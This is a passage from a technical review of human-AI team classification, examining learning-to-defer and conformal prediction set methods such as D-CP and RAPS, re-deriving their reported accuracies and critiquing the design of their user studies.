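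very close to the reported 72.25%. It appears that the model's top-1 prediction counts as the team's answer on every kept image. The sets play no part, so the accuracy gain is evidence for learning to defer, and the simulations can't tell us whether smaller sets help anyone.

Babbar and colleagues also report results with several simulated people voting on the deferred images. At 20% deferral, team accuracy is 79.0% on CIFAR-100 and 91.5% on CIFAR-10H. By the same arithmetic, even a panel that made no mistakes would reach only 78.4% and 91.2%. In those runs, the classifier probably either was a little more accurate than the table shows or deferred slightly more often.

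A more basic problem with the CIFAR-10H result is that the team, at 89.4% accuracy, does worse than the recorded annotators alone, who are right about 95% of the time. The classifier, which Babbar and colleagues trained for only five passes through the data, is right on 89% of the images it keeps, so replacing the person with it on those images lowers accuracy.

Deferral can improve on these annotators when the model is better and defers more. Mozannar and Sontag used the same dataset with a simulated annotator who was right 95.2% of the time. Their model classified about 52% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of them, which brought the team's accuracy to 96.3%.

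### Limiting the person's errors as well

D-CP's guarantee doesn't cover how well the person does on deferred cases. In the thesis, Babbar adds a second theorem that does. It uses two thresholds, one for how high the "defer" output must be before the model defers and one for including labels in a set. The user sets a maximum error rate for the person on deferred cases and a maximum miss rate for the sets on kept cases. The method then searches over pairs of thresholds, running a statistical test on each, to find pairs that meet both limits with a chosen probability.

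Babbar's slides illustrate this on CIFAR-100 with a simulated person who is 80% accurate and a classifier that is about 60% accurate. Both limits are 10%, and the method should meet them with 90% probability. It therefore has to find images on which the person's error rate is at most half the usual 20%.

That isn't always possible. When Babbar tried limits well below the person's usual error rate on another dataset, the method often satisfied them by deferring nothing. The theorem in the thesis also states the limit on the person's errors the wrong way round. Its formula gives the chance that the model defers when the person is wrong, while the text describes the chance that the person is wrong when the model defers. For example, if a person would get 20 of 100 images wrong, and the model defers ten images that include two of those, the first chance is 10% and the second is 20%. The proof's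 calculation uses the second, which is the one a user would care about.

### Deferring when the set is long

D-CP is meant to solve the problem of long sets. Babbar and colleagues rejected the simpler policy of deferring whenever the set is too long, because the person may also do poorly on those cases and because the coverage guarantee no longer applies to the cases that remain.

D-CP's own fix for the coverage problem is to use half of the calibration data to decide which sets are too long, drop the cases with long sets from the other half, and recalibrate on what is left. But the remaining sets might grow. Very long sets can have above-average coverage, as they did on ImageNet, so deferring them may require a lower threshold to restore 90% coverage for the rest.

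The worry about the person is harder to fix with only one person. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) gets around it by using several experts. When the set has more than one label, the method defers to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. If the set is "cat or dog", it takes each expert's past answers on cats and dogs, ignores any answer other than those two labels, and chooses the expert with the highest accuracy. An expert who is mediocre overall can still be the right choice. When the set has one label, the model answers without a person.

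The system needs no training beyond that of an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10H, it reached 99.2% accuracy and sent about half of the images to people, compared with 91.7% for the network alone and 98.95% for the best single expert. On photographs of skin lesions, with nine simulated experts, the system reached 89.6%, compared with 81.2% for the same type of network alone and 80.6% for the best expert.

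The best trained deferral method was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10H, at 99.6%, but it needed 50,000 labels from each expert instead of 1,500 and sent every image to a person. Bary and colleagues estimate that this kind of method reliably outperforms theirs only once each expert has labelled between 11,000 and 26,000 images.

Their method assumes that an expert is equally good at all images of a class, whereas a trained policy can learn that someone struggles with blurry images of cats, for example. It also doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy when it answers alone, because coverage is an average over sets of all sizes. Bary and colleagues instead choose the error rate that gives the highest accuracy on a separate labelled sample.

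## Do large sets mislead people, and does D-CP help?

Babbar and colleagues tested D-CP on 60 people from Prolific, in two groups of 30. (One caption in their supplement gives 15 per group.) Both groups labelled the same 15 CIFAR-100 photographs and gave the same ratings as in the first study. One group saw a RAPS set for every photograph. The other group used D-RAPS, which is D-CP with RAPS as its conformal method. D-RAPS showed a set for 12 photographs and left the other three to the participants. Both methods used α = 0.1, and D-RAPS had a deferral rate of 20%.

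For a photograph of a cockroach, the RAPS group read that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was cockroach, spider, rocket, lizard or otter, while the D-RAPS group read that it was 90% sure the answer was cockroach. For a photograph of a forest, the RAPS group saw a set of willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The D-RAPS group instead read that the classifier was really unsure and was deferring "to avoid misleading you with wrong suggestions".

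Those two examples reflect how the researchers chose the photographs. They drew 12 at random from those where both sets contained the true label and the D-RAPS set was smaller. For the other three, they chose photographs that D-RAPS deferred and whose RAPS sets missed the true label.

| Photographs | Measure | RAPS | D-RAPS | p value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.002 |
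| All 15 | Reported utility | 6.32 | 7.93 | < 0.001 |
| All 15 | Confidence | 7.28 | 7.31 | 0.862 |
| All 15 | Trust in the model | 6.87 | 8.00 | 0.006 |
| The 12 not deferred | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.058 |
| The 12 not deferred | Reported utility | 6.19 | 7.93 | < 0.001 |
| The 12 not deferred | Confidence | 7.31 | 7.78 | 0.059 |
| Easiest group | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.310 |
| Hardest group | Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.67 | < 0.001 |

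People with D-RAPS were nine percentage points more accurate overall. On the 12 photographs where both groups saw a set, the lead was seven points and was not quite statistically significant. The margin of error given for overall D-RAPS accuracy, ±0.08, doesn't fit the reported p value of 0.002, since margins that wide would give a p value of about 0.06. The margin is probably the misprint, because it is only ±0.05 on the 12 photographs.

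Babbar and colleagues' claim that accuracy rose most on the photographs the model found hardest is doubtful. They split the 15 photographs into three groups by difficulty and report results only for the easiest and hardest. If each group had five photographs, accuracy in the middle group works out to about 0.59 with RAPS and 0.78 with D-RAPS, a gain of about 19 points, compared with 12 in the hardest group. On the easiest photographs, D-RAPS users did slightly worse, but the researchers estimate that detecting a difference that small would take 218 participants per group.

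### The three deferred photographs

Babbar and colleagues don't report separate results for the three deferred photographs, but the averages for 15 and for 12 give them away. For accuracy with RAPS,

$$\frac{15 \times 0.67 - 12 \times 0.81}{3} = 0.11.$$

The same calculation gives the rest:

| The three deferred photographs | RAPS (set without the true label) | D-RAPS (no set) |
| --- | --- | --- |
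| Accuracy | about 0.11 | about 0.28 |
| Confidence | about 7.2 | about 5.4 |
| Reported utility | about 6.8 | not asked |

D-RAPS gave each person about 1.35 more right answers out of 15. Roughly 0.84 of these, or three fifths, came from smaller sets on the 12 photographs, and 0.51 came from withholding wrong sets on the other three. Because the published figures are rounded, smaller sets could account for anything from half to four fifths of the gain.

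The confidence figures are the study's best evidence that a wrong set misleads people. On these three photographs, the RAPS group was almost always wrong, yet about as confident as on the other 12. The D-RAPS group was right more often and much less confident. This difference in confidence disappears in the overall averages because D-RAPS users were more confident when they had a set and less confident when they didn't.

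Participants also rated the RAPS sets that missed the true label as slightly more useful (6.8) than the ones that contained it (6.2). The difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat reported utility as a measure of real benefit. The overall utility scores aren't quite comparable either, because participants rated usefulness only when they had a set. The D-RAPS average therefore leaves out the three photographs shown without one.

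### How the choice of photographs affects the result

The researchers' choice of photographs favors D-CP in each group. A smaller set helps if it drops wrong labels and hurts if it drops the true one, but the researchers excluded every photograph where the D-RAPS set had dropped the true label or was no smaller. At α = 0.1, about one in ten D-RAPS sets should miss the true label, but none of the 12 did. The seven-point gain is therefore what people get from a shorter list that contains the true label.

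Deferral had a similar advantage in the study. RAPS sets miss the true label for about 10% of photographs, and D-RAPS defers 20%. Even if D-RAPS deferred every miss, about half of the deferred photographs would lose a set that contains the true label. The study included no such photographs, so it measured the benefit of deferral but not the drawback of losing these sets.

A rough calculation suggests that this could reduce the gain on deferred photographs from 17 points to two or three. It assumes that accuracy rises by 17 points on half of these photographs and falls by 12 on the rest, where people lose a correct set. The 12 points is the difference between people with a correct RAPS set, who were right 81% of the time, and the 20 people who labelled random CIFAR-100 photographs without advice, who were right 69% of the time. The two groups labelled different photographs, so this figure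 is only a rough guide.

D-CP is supposed to defer cases that the person handles well, but people were right only 28% of the time on these three photographs. Three hand-picked photographs are weak evidence about the policy as a whole. Still, the classifier had presumably learned to defer from the simulated person who is right 70% of the time, and that figure contains no information about which photographs real people find hard.

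The trust ratings have the same problem as in the first study. The RAPS sets contained the true label for 12 of 15 photographs and the D-RAPS sets for 12 of 12. The deferral message may have raised trust further, because it presented the model's lack of a useful answer as a choice made for the participants' benefit. A message that said only "no suggestion for this image" would have separated the effect of deferring from the effect of the wording.

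Nobody in this study saw a top-1 prediction, so the study can't show whether D-CP works better than a single label. The study also had no group that saw ordinary RAPS sets at a higher error rate, which would also have been shorter. The gain on the 12 photographs is evidence for shorter correct sets in general, and D-CP is only one way to produce them.

### The "bias" measure

In their supplement, Babbar and colleagues go further and report that people are biased towards the wrong labels in large sets. They define bias as the share of answers that are both wrong and in the set:

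$$\text{Bias} = E\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x) \in \Gamma(x)]\;\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y]\big].$$

On the 12 photographs, the bias was 0.189 with RAPS and 0.063 with D-RAPS. On the three deferred photographs, it was 0.933 with RAPS. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller conclude that large sets can lead to serious mistakes.

This measure can't show that by itself, because a larger set contains more of the mistakes people would make anyway. Suppose one person in ten mistakes the cockroach for a spider, whatever the advice. That person's answer counts as bias with the five-label set, which includes "spider", but not with the one-label set. The bias falls from 0.1 to zero although nobody has changed their answer. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the 12 photographs without advice.

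The accuracy figures suggest that some of the drop is of this kind. With RAPS, 19% of answers on the 12 photographs were wrong, and nearly all of those were in the set. With D-RAPS, 12% were wrong, but only about half of the wrong answers were in the set. So the bias fell by almost 13 points while the error rate fell by seven.

People relied slightly less on the RAPS sets for the deferred photographs than for the other 12, although Babbar and colleagues also read the 0.933 as a sign that they relied on them much more. Every label in the sets for the deferred photographs was wrong, so every answer taken from them counts as bias, and the 0.933 means that people took their answer from the set 93% of the time. On the other 12 photographs, right and wrong answers from the set together make up almost 100% of all answers.

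For these three photographs, the D-RAPS group saw only the deferral message, so it is close to a group without advice. About 72% of its answers were wrong, so many of the RAPS group's errors would have happened without the sets, though perhaps with other wrong labels. The 17-point difference in accuracy between the two groups is the better estimate of harm. The true difference may be slightly larger, because a bias of 0.933 means that at most 6.7% of the RAPS group's answers were right, a little below the 11% implied by the accuracy tables. The difference agrees with earlier work by Bondi and colleagues, who found that for classifiers with only two labels, wrong predictions cause more errors than plain deferral.

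### How people use a set

A prediction set's effect on someone's answer depends on how they use the set. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use one, based partly on what participants in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues reported doing.

Some people form a first guess and then check whether it is in the set. Hullman and colleagues model this as a person who assigns a total probability of 1 − α to the labels in the set and α to the rest, keeping their own relative preferences within each group. This is an understandable but incorrect way to use the guarantee. In their example, someone gives A a probability of 50%, B 33% and C 17%, and then sees a 95% set containing B and C. A drops to 5% and B rises to 63%. In the case of the forest photograph, even a person who was nearly certain of "forest" would cut it to 10% after reading that the classifier was 90% sure the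 answer was one of five other labels. "Willow tree" would get most of the other 90%, because it is the only one of the five that looks anything like a forest.

Others use the set to narrow the options before they look closely. This saves effort when there are many labels, but they may never think of a label that the set leaves out. In the extreme case, a person picks at random from the set, but few participants in the second study can have done that. Each RAPS set for the 12 photographs had at least two labels, since it was larger than a D-RAPS set that contained the true label. Random picks would therefore have been right at most half the time, and people were right 81% of the time.

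A cautious person, like the doctor who has to rule out stomach cancer, might instead choose the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite recent theoretical work proving that this is the best policy for someone who knows only the set and wants protection against the worst case. They find no single best way to use a set for someone who just wants to be right as often as possible.

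### Tuning the error rate and restricting the answer

If people differ in how they use sets, there is no particular reason to fix α at 0.1. Straitouri and colleagues, whose system restricts the expert to the set, used simulations to search for the error rate at which the expert does best. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) followed this up in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with a study of 2,751 people from Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

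For each photograph, the researchers showed people every set that their classifier and calibration set could produce at any error rate, which avoids the problem of hand-picked sets. Among sets that contained the true label, people did better with smaller ones, except on easy photographs. This result supports smaller sets much more strongly than the 12 photographs in the D-CP study do.

They also compared a strict version, where people had to choose from the set, with a lenient one that added the option "Other". The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive error rate. In the lenient version, people have to judge when the set is wrong, and they aren't good at it. Babbar and colleagues' figures also support the strict version. On the 12 photographs, about 6% of the D-RAPS group's answers were wrong labels from outside a set that contained the right one. The strict version would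 have prevented those answers.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the best error rate by learning from people's answers as they come in. With 120 calibration images, they have only 120 different thresholds to try. The method assumes that a person who finds the true label in a set would also find it in any smaller set that still contains it, and that a person who fails would also fail with a larger set. One answer then shows what would have happened under at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers can replace 120. In their data, the error rates found this way led to higher accuracy than the one chosen with the earlier model of an expert. They say deferral could be combined with either version and see no reason it would change their conclusion, but they didn't test this.

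Under the strict version, nobody shown the RAPS set for the forest photograph could have answered "forest", even people who would have recognised it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. Their method keeps the frequency of such cases below a limit the user sets. On data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising accuracy.

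### Choosing which wrong labels to show

Shorter sets aren't always better, because some wrong labels are more tempting than others. De Toni, Okati and colleagues give an example in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) with three labels, whose true probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the first label is true, the person picks among all three at random. When the second or third is true, the person picks correctly 60% of the time and picks the first 40% of the time, but never confuses the second with the third.

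The usual conformal methods add labels in order of probability, so they can offer only the first label, the first two or all three. If the person has to choose from the set, these sets give accuracies of 40%, 41% and 49%. The best set leaves out the most likely label and contains the second and third. The person then always chooses correctly when the true label is one of those two, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

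De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently when there are many labels. Even getting close to the best set is hard in the worst case. They instead propose a greedy method that starts with an empty set, repeatedly adds the label that most improves the person's estimated accuracy, and keeps the best set it finds. The method needs a table of how often the person mistakes each label for each of the others. By the method's own estimate, the person is never less accurate with this set than with a conformal set built from the same ranking of labels.

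The researchers tested the method only on simulated people. On the noisiest photographs from the same 16-category collection, the simulated people were right 60.3% of the time working alone, 86.0% with the best conformal method and 87.4% with the greedy method. On the clearest photographs, both methods gave 95.7%. The comparison favours the greedy method because the simulated people behaved exactly as it assumes.

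In one of their tests on artificial data, the greedy sets were larger on average than the conformal ones, but they included both the true label and the most tempting wrong one only a third to a half as often. If real people behave similarly, the length of a set matters less than whether it contains the mistake a person is likely to make. The cockroach set is consistent with this. Few people would pick "rocket" or "otter", so most of the benefit probably comes from removing "spider".

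Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use similar tables of confusions to choose people instead of labels. For each image, their method drops anyone whose first guess is outside the conformal set, picks the people most reliable for that image from those left, and usually combines their answers by majority vote. In simulations using people's recorded answers for two image collections, it was more accurate than choosing people at random.

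### Building the set together

In all of these methods the model makes the set. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) let the person propose one first. The model then removes unlikely labels from the proposal and adds likely ones the person missed. It uses two thresholds, a lenient one for labels the person listed and a stricter one for the others, or the reverse if that suits the data. Calibrating each threshold separately gives two guarantees. If the person's set contains the true label, the final set keeps it with at least a chosen probability, and if the person missed it, the final set recovers it with at least a second chosen probability.

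This addresses the forest problem because a person who thinks of "forest" can put it on the list, and the model will rarely remove it. For 80% of the noisiest photographs from the 16-category collection, the true label was one of the two that human annotators chose most often. The joint sets contained the true label for 90% of the noisiest photographs and averaged 1.49 labels, while sets from the model alone averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage.

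The researchers also tried the method on synthetic patient records, with GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o as the model, and on predicting crime rates. They used lists from a rule-based diagnostic system in place of a doctor, and noisy versions of the true values in place of a crime expert. With GPT-5, coverage rose from 71% for a single diagnosis to 91% for joint sets, which averaged 1.59 labels. With GPT-4o, the joint sets reached 90% coverage but averaged 2.84 labels. These tests measured coverage and set size, and nobody used the final sets to make a decision.

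The 2026 study by Noorani and colleagues extends the method to several rounds, with the person and the model revising their sets in turn. The user decides what counts as harm. For example, the model might have to keep the true label if the person has ever proposed it, or only if the person has insisted on it for two rounds. Once the true answer to each case is known, the method adjusts its thresholds so that the long-run rate of violations stays near the chosen limit, however people behave. The researchers tested it on medical diagnosis, with language models playing both parts, and on the 50 people who counted shapes. In both, tightening or loosening the limits changed the accuracy of the final answers in predictable ways.
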